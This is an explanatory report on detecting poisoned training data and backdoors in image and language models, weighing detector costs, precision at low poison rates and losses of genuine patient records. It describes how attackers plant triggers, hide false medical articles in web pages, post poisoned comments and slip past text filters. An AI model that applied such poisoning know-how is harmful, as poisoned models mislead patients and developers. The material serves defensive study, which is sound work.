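Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on about 50,000 small images. A pool of a million chest X-rays is 20 times larger, and a language model may learn from hundreds of millions of documents. At that scale, most detectors spend most of their computing time training the network twice, once to find the poisoned records and once after deleting them. Scoring the records adds little computation unless the score measures each record's influence on the model. With medical text, accuracy is a bigger problem than computation, because ordinary filters cannot distinguish plausible false statements from true ones.

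### How the work grows

A nearest-neighbour detector that compares every record with every other must check n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n records, or about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs for a million X-rays. If each X-ray's representation has 1,000 numbers, the search takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which one modern graphics processor (GPU) can do in a few minutes. The work grows with the square of n, so a hundred million records would take 10,000 times as long, or weeks on the same GPU.

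Approximate search avoids most of the comparisons. One common kind of index sorts the million representations into about 1,000 groups of similar records. To find a record's neighbours, the program searches only the ten nearest groups, which takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. It will sometimes miss a true neighbour in a group it did not search. A missed neighbour can raise a record's distance score but never lower it, so some genuine records will cross the threshold only because the search missed their neighbours.

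The spectral signatures method finds the main direction in a class without comparing pairs of records. It builds a covariance matrix, which takes about n × d² multiplications for n records represented by d numbers each, then decomposes the matrix, which takes about d³ regardless of the number of records. With d at 1,000, a million X-rays need about 10¹² multiplications, 500 times fewer than the all-pairs search. The computation for clustering also grows in proportion to n, although Chen and colleagues' most reliable test requires training a new network for every suspect group.

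Gradients take more computation than representations. A network produces a representation in one forward pass over the record, but a gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Calculating a gradient for every record therefore takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training. Storage is a bigger problem, because a typical image network has about 25 million parameters and each gradient contains one number per parameter. A million gradients would fill about 100 terabytes, so methods that use gradients compress them or use only part of the network.

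Retraining the model without each record in turn is infeasible. If one training run takes 100 GPU-hours, a million runs would take a single GPU more than 11,000 years.

| Detector | How the work grows with n | Complete first training run on the suspect data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere and slab filters | In proportion to n | No |
| Nearest neighbours, all pairs | With n² | Only if it uses representations from a network trained on that data |
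| Loss filter | In proportion to n | Yes |
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering | In proportion to n | Yes |
| Confusion Training, ASSET | Further rounds of training | Yes |
| EPIC | Repeated comparisons of gradients within each class | No, it works during the training run |
| SAGE | In proportion to n | No |
| Influence scores | At least one gradient per record | Yes |
| Retraining without each record | n training runs | Yes, and n more |

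A developer can skip the first training run by taking representations from a network trained on other data. SAGE does this and took four minutes to process 50,000 images, a rate at which a million images of the same small size would take about 80 minutes. *TraceGuard* (2026) also scores image-text pairs without first training the model it protects. However, skipping that run can make poisons harder to detect. Tran and colleagues proposed that poisons stand apart because training on them amplifies the trigger, and a network trained without the trigger has not learned to amplify it.

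### Screening 2.3 million images and captions

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports these measurements for a dataset larger than the X-ray pool, made up of captioned photographs from the web and containing no patient data. The training method, CLIP, trains one network on the images and another on the text so that the representation of each image lies close to that of its caption. The data have no class labels, so detectors that process one class at a time must be changed before they can run.

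The dataset, CC3M, originally had about three million pairs, but many links had expired, so Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million. In one attack, they stamped a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 0.01% of the images and gave those images captions such as "a photo of a banana". About 230 poisoned pairs, close to the 250 in the hypothetical X-ray pool, were enough for the backdoor to work on every test image.

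To find the poisons, they trained a network on all the pairs and looked for images in unusually empty neighbourhoods. Their main score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), is

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ [r(q) / r(o)]^m(o).

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of the image q. Here r is the distance from an image to its own k-th nearest neighbour, and m(o) is an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy around o. A score above 1 suggests that q has more empty space around it than its neighbours do. Huang and colleagues set k to 16.

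Checking every image against every other would have taken about 2.6 × 10¹² comparisons. Comparing each image only with the contents of a random batch of 2,048 pairs cut the work about 1,100-fold.

Batching also keeps poisons from being one another's neighbours, the weakness that Koh and colleagues exploited in the older filter. A random batch contains on average 0.2 of the 230 poisons, so a poison is usually the only one in its batch. This stops working when poisons are common. At a 10% poison rate, a batch held about 200 of them, and the score's AUROC fell to 0.65. It returned to almost 1 when Huang and colleagues raised k to 256, more than the number of poisons in a batch.

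A rare disease would look much like a rare trigger. If 200 patients in a million have the disease, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.4 of them on average. Batching therefore also separates these patients' records from the similar records that would have made them look ordinary.

Scoring took about 15 minutes on four GPUs, or one GPU-hour. Two older backdoor detectors took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. But the first training run had already taken about 100 GPU-hours, and retraining took about 100 more. The 1-to-100 ratio is roughly as expected, since training made 30 passes over the data and each took about three times as much compute as a forward pass.

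Detection quality depended on the network. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for all ten attacks with ResNet-50, a widely used design, but ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 with a vision transformer, a newer design. A cut-off that caught 95% of the poisoned images also flagged between 0.03% and 11% of the genuine images with ResNet-50, and between 7% and 80% with the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 even if the final model uses a different design.

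They then deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, about 230,000 in all, and trained a new network on the rest. Attack success fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks they tried. For the other two, it fell from 79% to 10% and from 75% to 15%. Accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point. Deleting just 1% of the pairs was enough against the simple patch.

This result is not a reliable guide to patient records. Some of the outliers in CC3M were useless, such as a notice reading "this image is no longer available" above the caption of a photograph that had disappeared. The networks were also weak to begin with, at about 17% accuracy. A hospital archive probably contains fewer broken files, so more of its top-scoring 10% would be unusual scans from real patients.

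Genuine records can create a backdoor by accident, which complicates the idea of a false positive. When Huang and colleagues checked the highest-scoring images in CC3M itself, they found similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which appeared 798 times. They reconstructed a trigger pattern from these pictures and added it to test images. In 92% of tests on their own network and 99% on a publicly released one, the pattern caused the kind of error a planted backdoor would cause. Apparently nobody had planned this, but a developer would still be right to delete most of the pictures.

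### Influence scores for large models

Suppose a hospital discovers that its classifier has misread a scan and wants to know which training records are responsible. An influence score estimates how much the model's output on one test case would change if a given training record were missing. The usual formula is

influence(z, q) ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z is the training record, q the test case, ∇L the gradient of the loss, and H a table of how the gradient changes when the parameters change. A high score means that training on z lowered the loss on q. If q is the misread scan with its wrong label attached, the poisons behind the error should score highly.

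H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can calculate it in full for a large network. *LoRIF* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to compress every gradient to D numbers and work with a D-by-D matrix. A larger D gives more accurate scores, but memory use grows with the square of D, and at D = 100,000 the matrix alone takes about 40 gigabytes. The developer indexes the training data once and can reuse the stored results for every later question. *LoRIF* did this for a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

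*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives a formula for the total computation needed to train a model and score its training examples. For a model with p parameters and n examples of T tokens each, training takes about 6pTn operations, computing the gradients takes the same again, and compressing each gradient to k numbers takes 2kpn. In the paper's set-up, training is 22% of the total, so scoring takes about 3.5 times as much computation as training. Using several models to improve the scores multiplies the total by the number of models.

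Those figures are for a language model trained with one pass over its data. For an image classifier trained with 30 passes, the gradients add proportionally less computation because they require only one more pass, although compressing them can still take a lot of computation. A developer might also calculate the scores on a smaller model, because the paper's main finding is that training data affect small and large models in consistent ways.

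Several newer methods reduce the cost:

- *STRIDE* (2026) reports results for language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens, and runs about ten times faster than the best earlier method. Two simple baselines in the same comparison took 8 and 24 hours, and their scores had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the measured effects of changing the training data.
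- *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the table H with random sampling. On the largest models tested, this was about 100 times faster than a standard approximation. The benchmark covered only 400 text sequences and 18 questions, however, and the older method's large set-up cost becomes less important when a developer has many questions to ask.
- Because influence methods need a gradient for every example in the pool, *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small network to imitate their rankings.
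- *TiKMiX* (2025) considers scores for single examples too expensive in large-scale pretraining and scores whole domains of data instead.

The last idea would suit a pool with 50 contributing hospitals, because the developer would need 50 scores instead of a million. A high score could direct investigators to one hospital, but it would not identify the poisoned X-rays there. If there were 250 of them among 20,000 genuine ones, they could easily change the hospital's average too little to be noticed.

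Influence scores need a test case, so even those that take little compute are better suited to investigating an attack after it is discovered than to routine sanitisation. They could then also supply the confirmed poisons that SAGE needs.

### False medical text in a language model's training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when misinformation enters a language model's training data. They used the Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes medical research from PubMed. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that they used AI to generate 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. For one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and cost US$5.

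The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. Tangermann writes that a model poisoned in this way "falls apart", which considerably exaggerates a 4.8% rise. But the attack needed no trigger, so a patient could receive false vaccine advice by asking an ordinary question. Souly and colleagues' model, by contrast, wrote gibberish only after a particular phrase.

An attacker would not need access to the dataset. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, explains that somebody could hide a false article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a program collecting training text might. Its example is a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated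 web sources.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. Goh and colleagues point out that the early medical benchmarks consist mainly of closed, exam-style questions, which test factual recall. A model can answer these correctly and still write something harmful when a patient asks an open question. A simpler reason is that few benchmark questions are likely to concern the attacker's chosen topic. Goh and colleagues expect that longer tests of clinical reasoning would expose a poisoned model more often, which is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

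TechSpot reports that attempts to repair the model afterwards also failed, as neither careful prompting nor instruction tuning (further training on example requests and answers) removed the effect.

Alber and colleagues instead built a check on what the model writes, using a biomedical knowledge graph. This is a database of verified links between medical terms, such as one recording that a certain drug treats a certain disease.

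1. The model writes an answer.
2. A program finds the medical terms in the answer and the phrases that connect them.
3. The program looks for each connection in the knowledge graph.
4. It flags an answer that contains a connection the graph does not support.

If the model wrote that an antibiotic cures influenza, the program would find both terms in the graph but no such link between them.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, although Artsi and colleagues report 81.3%. Either way, about one flagged item in five was harmless. NYU Langone says the check runs in near-real time on ordinary computers and works with any model.

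This check screens the model's output rather than sanitising the training data, so the false articles stay in the training set and the model remains poisoned. Hospitals that buy a finished model can use the check without seeing the training data. It also avoids the main harm of false positives in clinical datasets, the loss of patients' records, because a false alarm only withholds one answer. However, the check may flag a correct statement about a recent discovery if the graph has no link for it, and it may miss an answer that does harm by leaving out a warning but contains no false link.

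### Filtering text before training

Developers filter web text before they train on it. Their programs discard pages with odd symbols, heavy repetition or very short sentences, and some use a classifier trained to recognise good writing. A false medical article in fluent prose has none of these faults. It differs from a sound one only in its claims, and checking those takes medical knowledge. Even a filter that could check claims would have to handle articles that quote a false claim to refute it, and old papers whose advice was reasonable when published.

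Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that ordinary filters are a poor test of correctness. They studied Poison Fountain, a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect AI training data. They inspected its code samples and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering process for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also tested pages from "tarpits", websites that trap these programs in endless generated text. Adding a full stop to the end of every paragraph raised the share of pages that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. One tarpit page had already reached FineWeb, a public training dataset.

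A filter can remove most poisoned pages and still not have detected any poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated what would happen to false claims posted as comments on web pages. They simulated the posting, so no real site was affected. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 (the page has a comment section) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013.

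The filters discarded 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of page with its original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between these rates. At these odds, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poisons, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense. But about two-thirds of the plausible false claims survived, because a good rewrite preserves what the original text claims.

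Later training may weaken such claims. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, and models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. Instruction tuning failed in Alber and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams measured different things, and a slight preference between company names may be easier to remove than a set of false medical claims.

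Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web collections, so a developer can run a more elaborate detector on them, but the results have been no better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses and on both together. Most combinations of detector and text found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378. The poisoned examples read like ordinary ones on the right subject.

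Filtering by loss did no better than chance in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025). Of the dataset's 10,000 examples, 1% were poisons that taught a model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the dataset with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons. This is probably because a refusal is easier to learn than a full answer, so the poisons did not have an unusually high loss.

Cruder text is easier to catch. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes undisguised pretraining poisons, all of which a standard quality classifier rated as low quality. Filters are worth running because they cost little and stop careless attackers. However, none of these experiments used clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and broken sentences. A filter trained to prefer polished prose could discard many genuine notes and keep a well-written false one.

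Because poisoned records are hard to identify from their content, Goh and colleagues advise developers to check where data came from. They recommend choosing sources with more human moderation and documenting each dataset's origin, who selected it and which filters they applied. For notes from patient records, this includes the hospital system and the dates. This documentation would help developers exclude anonymous web pages, but it would do little against an insider or the recruits Abtahi and colleagues describe, who report scripted symptoms, because the resulting notes would come from a trusted system.

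### When hospitals cannot pool their records

In federated learning, a central server averages the hospitals' model updates and never receives their X-rays, so no detector can examine a million records together. A detector must run either inside one hospital, on that hospital's records alone, or on the server, where it can check only the updates.

Running the check inside one hospital takes very little computing. A site with 20,000 X-rays has about 200 million pairs to compare, 2,500 times fewer than the full pool. If all the poisoned records came from that site, they would also make up a larger share of its data than of the pool. However, the check only works if the hospital runs it honestly, which is reasonable to expect when the attacker is a single technician but not when the attacker controls the hospital's computers. A single site may also have only one or two patients with an uncommon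 disease, and their records would look more isolated there than in the pool.

The server has even less to compare, since 50 hospitals send only 50 updates per round. Each update combines the effects of thousands of records, so a few hundred poisoned records may barely change it. Updates also differ even without poisoning, because a children's hospital and a cancer centre treat different patients and will push the model in different directions. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that such differences make malicious behaviour harder to detect, and describes an attack called CollaPois that exploits them.

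A common defence is to replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates, such as the median. Abtahi and colleagues consider these rules inadequate against a skilled attacker, who can adjust an update until it falls within the normal range. Privacy protocols may also prevent the server from inspecting individual updates. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that such an attack would go unnoticed for more than a year, but this is their judgement and not a measurement. They suggest comparing the hospitals' local models and having staff investigate those that disagree most with the others, but they describe this proposal as unvalidated.

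A mistake on the server also does more harm, because when the server rejects a hospital's update, the model loses everything it would have learned from that hospital in that round. To keep out 250 poisoned records, the server might have to discard the contribution of 20,000 genuine ones.

Some detectors could work across hospitals without moving any X-rays. For spectral signatures, each hospital could send the server two totals for each class: the sum of its representations and the sum of their outer products. If each representation has 1,000 numbers, the hospital would send about a million numbers per class, however many patients it has. The server would add the totals, calculate the exact covariance of the whole pool and send back the main direction, which each hospital would use to score its own records. A nearest-neighbour search could not work this way because it needs the representations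 themselves. The scheme still depends on hospitals reporting their totals honestly, and totals from a very small class could reveal something about individual patients.

Privacy law can allow this sort of checking. Abtahi and colleagues note that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and the European Union's GDPR both permit some processing of patient data for health care operations or legitimate security interests. A hospital would need a formal monitoring protocol and a documented reason. But most hospitals avoid large-scale searches for anomalies across identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

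## How many genuine records are flagged for each poison found

A detector that flags only a small share of genuine records can still flag far more genuine records than poisoned ones, because a large dataset contains so many more genuine records. With 250 poisons among a million X-rays, a detector with excellent published results would flag about 219 genuine records for every poison it found. The exact ratio depends on the poison rate, which the developer does not know, and if the data are clean, every deletion removes a genuine record.

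### The precision formula

Let p be the poison rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, all written as fractions. A dataset of N records has pN poisons, of which the detector flags rpN. It also has (1 − p)N genuine records, of which the detector flags f(1 − p)N. Precision is the poisoned share of everything flagged, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)].

The number of genuine records flagged for each poison found is f(1 − p) / (rp).

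For the pool of a million X-rays, p is 0.00025. Suppose the detector has a recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%. *TraceGuard* reports these averages for collections of images paired with text, and they may not hold for X-rays. The detector finds 246 of the 250 poisons. It also flags 5.4% of the 999,750 genuine records, or about 54,000, so its precision is 0.45%.

The table keeps recall at 98.4% and changes only the false-positive rate.

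| False-positive rate | Genuine records flagged | Genuine records flagged per poison found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | about 54,000 | 219 | 0.45% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 41 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.025% | about 250 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 0.04 | 96% |

Finding all 250 poisons at the same false-positive rate of 5.4% would raise precision only from 0.45% to 0.46%. For half the flags to be right, f(1 − p) must equal rp, which puts the false-positive rate at about 0.025%. As a rule of thumb, a detector with high recall reaches that precision only if its false-positive rate is no higher than the poison rate.

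The same detector would have much higher precision in an experiment with a higher poison rate. Its precision would be 1.8% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 16% at 1%, and 67% at 10%. Many of the experiments described earlier used poison rates of 1% or more, so their precision figures are a poor guide to precision on a hospital's data.

Precision also falls as a dataset grows if the number of poisons stays the same, and Souly and colleagues found that attackers need about the same number of poisons however large the dataset is. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If genuine documents were about as long, the 260 billion training tokens for their largest model would make up roughly 155 million documents. A detector with the same two rates would discard more than eight million genuine documents to find 246 poisons, or about 34,000 for each poison found.

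### The base-rate fallacy

Doctors face the same problem when they test for rare diseases. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who do not. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

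Axelsson applied the calculation to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Those 20 records are an even smaller share of the total than the poisons in the X-ray pool. Even a program that recognised all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such a program can be. He also expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. But if a sanitisation program deletes records automatically, nobody may notice that most of its deletions are wrong.

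More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that security researchers still did not clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

Some poison detectors wrongly flag only about 0.1% of genuine records. Confusion Training did so on ImageNet, as did the detector in Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021). In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, whose labels it guesses. Carlini's attack adds a chain of unlabelled images that change gradually from a correctly labelled picture into the target picture, and the model passes the first picture's label along the chain. His detector records how the model's prediction for each image changes after every pass over the data. It flags images whose predictions closely follow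 those of a few others, as happens in the chain.

This detector found every poison whether or not the attack worked. It flagged no genuine images when the attack worked and 0.1% of them when it failed. Deleting the flagged images did not significantly reduce accuracy. Carlini's explanation is that the genuine images most likely to be flagged were near-duplicates of one another.

In one of Carlini's CIFAR-10 runs, 0.2% of the images were poisoned. There, about two-thirds of the images flagged by a detector with perfect recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would be poisoned. In the X-ray pool, about one in five of the images flagged by the same detector would be poisoned.

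### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

Papers on poisoning use the term "false-positive rate" for two quantities. Qi and colleagues use it in the usual sense, the share of all genuine records that the detector flags. Han and colleagues report the "false-positive rate among removed examples", which is the share of removed records that are genuine. Statisticians call this share the false discovery proportion, which equals one minus precision.

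The two figures can differ greatly. In one test on CIFAR-10, SAGE removed 847 images on average, 347 of them genuine. Genuine images therefore made up 41% of the removals, but SAGE removed only 0.7% of the dataset's 49,500 genuine images. At that 0.7% rate, it would remove about 7,000 genuine records from the X-ray pool. A reader who mistook the 41% for this rate would expect it to remove about 410,000.

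If SAGE kept its 0.7% false-positive rate in the X-ray pool and found all 250 poisons, about 97% of the records it removed would be genuine, compared with 41% in the experiment.

Which method looks better can depend on the measure. In the same test, deep k-NN removed 187 genuine images, or 0.4% of the genuine images, compared with 0.7% for SAGE. But it found so few poisons that 74% of the images it removed were genuine, compared with 41% for SAGE. A hospital needs the share of all genuine records removed to estimate how many patients' records it will lose, and precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) to judge how far to trust a flag.

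The false-alarm rate is easily confused with precision, as Axelsson's paper shows. He defines the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but later writes of a "50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms, which describes precision.

### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the poison rate

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, points out that users of score-based detectors must set the cut-off for deletion by rule of thumb or from the poison rate, which they rarely know. The paper therefore treats working without a hand-set cut-off as a practical requirement for a detector.

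The simplest rule deletes a fixed share of the records. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of image-caption pairs with the highest scores. In the X-ray pool, this rule would delete 100,000 records. Even if a perfect detector placed all 250 poisons among them, the hospital would lose 399 genuine records for each poison removed.

Deleting a fixed share of the highest-scoring records also relies on poisons always scoring high. Huang and colleagues tested a score based on the local dimension of the data, and it tended to be higher for poisons when they were rare. At a poison rate of 10%, however, every poison scored below every genuine image, so deleting the top 10% would have removed only genuine images.

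Other methods start from a guess at the largest likely number of poisons. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE delete 1.5 times that number of records. If a hospital assumed that up to 1% of its million records might be poisoned, it would delete 15,000 records, at least 14,750 of them genuine. If it guessed 100 poisons instead, it would delete only 150 records and leave at least 100 of the 250 poisons in place, which could be enough for the attack to work.

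TRIM, the trimming method for regression, has the same difficulty. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) finds that TRIM does worse when the guessed number of poisons is too high or too low. It proposes a version called iTrim, which infers the number by looking for the point where the training loss changes dramatically, because this happens once the last poisons are gone. On 26 datasets, a wide range of thresholds for this change worked about equally well, and the paper uses 0.001.

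That setting may be too coarse for very rare poisons. The paper scales all values to between 0 and 1, so if the loss is an average squared error and the predictions stay in the same range, each record's squared error is at most 1. The 250 poisons in a million records would then add no more than 0.00025 to the average, a quarter of the change iTrim is set to detect.

### How TraceGuard chooses what to delete

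*TraceGuard*, published in September 2026, also infers the cut-off from the data. It works on images paired with text and starts from the idea that a few poisons can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. They might share an unusual phrase, for example, or link one kind of picture with the wrong kind of text. TraceGuard uses pretrained networks to represent the images and text, and then calculates six features for every pair:

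- Neighbour support, which counts as two features, tests whether the ten most similar images have similar text, and whether the ten most similar texts have similar images.
- Neighbour disagreement tests whether moving to a similar image and then to a similar text leads to the same records as taking those steps in the opposite order.
- The support gap measures how much closer a record is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
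- Text-span frequency gives the share of the dataset that contains the record's most common phrase.
- Erasure gain measures how much better the text matches the text of similar images after one phrase is deleted.

A genuine record can have an extreme value on any of these, so TraceGuard looks for records that rank high in several ways.

1. Turn the features into percentiles and combine them into five rankings of the whole dataset.
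2. Count how many of the five rankings place each record in their top 10%.
3. Choose the ranking whose top records most often rank high in the others too.
4. Consider the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on, up to 70%, of that ranking. For each share s, calculate the contrast c, which is the average count inside the group minus the average count outside it. Among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, choose the one with the largest value of s(c − 2). If none qualifies, choose 1%.
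5. Look for a better group, such as all the records that contain an uncommon phrase found in much of the first group, or a few top records followed by a sharp drop in a feature's values. Delete the qualifying group with the highest contrast, or the first group if no other qualifies.

Suppose the top 5% of records have an average count of 3.5 and the top 10% an average of 2.8. The contrasts are about 3.16 and 2.56. This makes s(c − 2) 0.058 for the top 5% and 0.056 for the top 10%, so TraceGuard would choose 5%.

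Every ranking has a top 10%, whether or not the dataset contains poison, so the count always averages about 0.5. The rankings also share features, so they partly agree even on clean data. The contrast can therefore show that some records are unusual in several ways, but no fixed level of it separates an attack from ordinary variation.

### TraceGuard's results on poisoned data

The developers tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations, covering models that match images with text and models that write text about images. Its recall was at least 90% in every configuration. VDC, the next best filter by average recall, found 46.9% of the poisons and removed 23.0% of the genuine records.

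TraceGuard's false-positive rate averaged 5.4% but ranged from zero, in three configurations, to 16.17%. The highest rate came in the only configuration whose data included real chest X-rays, which were mixed with everyday photographs. The result is weak evidence about medical images because it does not show how many of the genuine records removed were X-rays, but it gives no reason to expect a hospital to do better than average. At a rate of 16.17%, the pool of a million would lose about 650 genuine records for each poison found.

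TraceGuard, which uses the data to choose what share of records to remove, reduced the success rates of all five attacks tested to 3.2% or less, while a fixed 5% rule left them between 59% and 100%. When poisons made up 20% of one dataset, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the records, including every poison.

The same attack, BadCLIP++, also produced the most worrying result for a hospital. At all four poison rates tested between zero and 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data and missed every poison. In the main experiments, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons when they made up about 0.3% of the data, so rarity alone does not explain the failure. A similar failure in the X-ray pool would delete 100,000 genuine records and leave all 250 poisons. The recall of 98.4% in the worked example may therefore be far too high.

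The share of genuine records removed also depends on the pretrained network. For one attack, TraceGuard found every poisoned record with either of two networks, but it removed 7.39% of the genuine records with one and 49.90% with the other. A hospital that did not know which of its records were poisoned could not tell which network was better.

### TraceGuard on data with no poison

TraceGuard's developers also ran it on datasets they had not poisoned. They used captioned web photographs from CC3M and two parts of COCO, which contains captioned everyday photographs. They then mixed equal numbers of records from these three sources and from CIRR, an image search dataset.

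| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO, training part | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.77% |
| All four together | – | 20.00% |

When no group stands out, the method's first choice is its minimum, 1%. It removed at least 5% of every clean dataset, so it must have found groups that seemed to stand out. On CC3M, it removed 43.46% of the records in the top tenth for three or more features, compared with 2.81% of those in the top tenth for none. Unusual values on several features therefore did not prove poisoning. In COCO's validation set, however, the method was slightly less likely to remove records with several extreme values.

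Mixing the sources raised CC3M's losses from 5% to 41%, although its records were no more suspicious than before. In a pool of X-rays from 50 hospitals, a hospital with different scanners or reporting habits might likewise lose a large share of its records. The test included no medical data, so it is unknown how often this would happen. TraceGuard's developers warn against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm.

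### When the data are probably clean

A hospital could not tell from the number of deleted records whether it had been attacked. TraceGuard removed 5.00% of CC3M both when the dataset contained BadCLIP++ poisons and when it was clean. At that rate, it would delete about 50,000 records from the X-ray pool whether or not the pool was poisoned. Other detectors also raise false alarms, as Tamang's clustering did on clean CIFAR-10 with two of its five seeds.

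Most hospitals cannot be sure whether their data contain poison, so the calculation should include the chance of an attack. Suppose a hospital group thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has planted 250 poisons in its million records. With the rates from the worked example, a detector would find 2.5 poisons on average and flag about 54,000 genuine records, or roughly 22,000 for each poison found. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would still flag about 400 genuine records for each poison. These ratios don't measure harm, and a single working backdoor could do far more damage than the loss of one X-ray.

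*UltraClean* (2023), which describes another backdoor filter, is less concerned about false positives, but its evidence does not support its claim that the filter is safe to use "under any circumstance". The claim is based on a test with a clean dataset, where the model's accuracy stayed at about 86% after filtering. With the same setting on a poisoned set of road signs, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.5%. Average accuracy can also stay the same while a model gets worse at a few uncommon kinds of case.

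A more cautious approach is to decide whether the dataset has been poisoned before deleting anything. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as a separate goal from finding the poisoned images. Few of the detectors described so far make that decision reliably.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests a comparable check that repairs a trained model only if it finds signs of a backdoor. The check raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models. Repairing those 12 lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by at most 4.7.

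The base-rate problem applies to whole models and datasets too. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, and the check caught every backdoored model but also flagged a quarter of the clean ones, only about 4% of its alarms would be real. A hospital would need other evidence of an attack, such as a compromised account or altered files, before an alarm could justify deleting patients' records.

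## Why genuine records from small patient groups are flagged

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can remove far more than 1% of a small patient group's genuine records. If it deleted half the records of a group that makes up 2% of the dataset and none of anyone else's, the rate would still be 1%. Small groups are at particular risk because many detectors flag records that are few in number, far from the bulk of the data or hard for a network to learn. Poisoned records often fit that description, but so do the records of patients with rare diseases. The most direct evidence of this effect comes from photographs of birds and celebrities rather than clinical data. No published study appears to have counted how many genuine records a poison detector removes from each patient group.

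### What rare cases and poisons have in common

About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, a condition in which the heart and other internal organs are mirrored left to right. The pool of a million chest X-rays might include 100 such patients. Most would have healthy lungs and a correct label of "no finding". But because their hearts are on the right, their X-rays lie far from the average and have few close neighbours, so a distance filter or a nearest-neighbour filter could delete them.

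A loss filter can also flag a correct diagnosis. In some people with weakened immune systems, the X-ray is almost clear in the early stages of pneumonia, and doctors diagnose it from a CT scan or a laboratory test. A classifier that has only the X-ray will give the correct label, "pneumonia", a low probability, so the filter cannot distinguish this record from one whose label somebody has flipped.

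Children are unusual in a mostly adult dataset because their chests are smaller and an infant's heart takes up a share of the chest that would suggest disease in an adult. A hospital could not safely exempt children from filtering, because Kulkarni and colleagues found that patients under 20 were the easiest age group to target with flipped labels.

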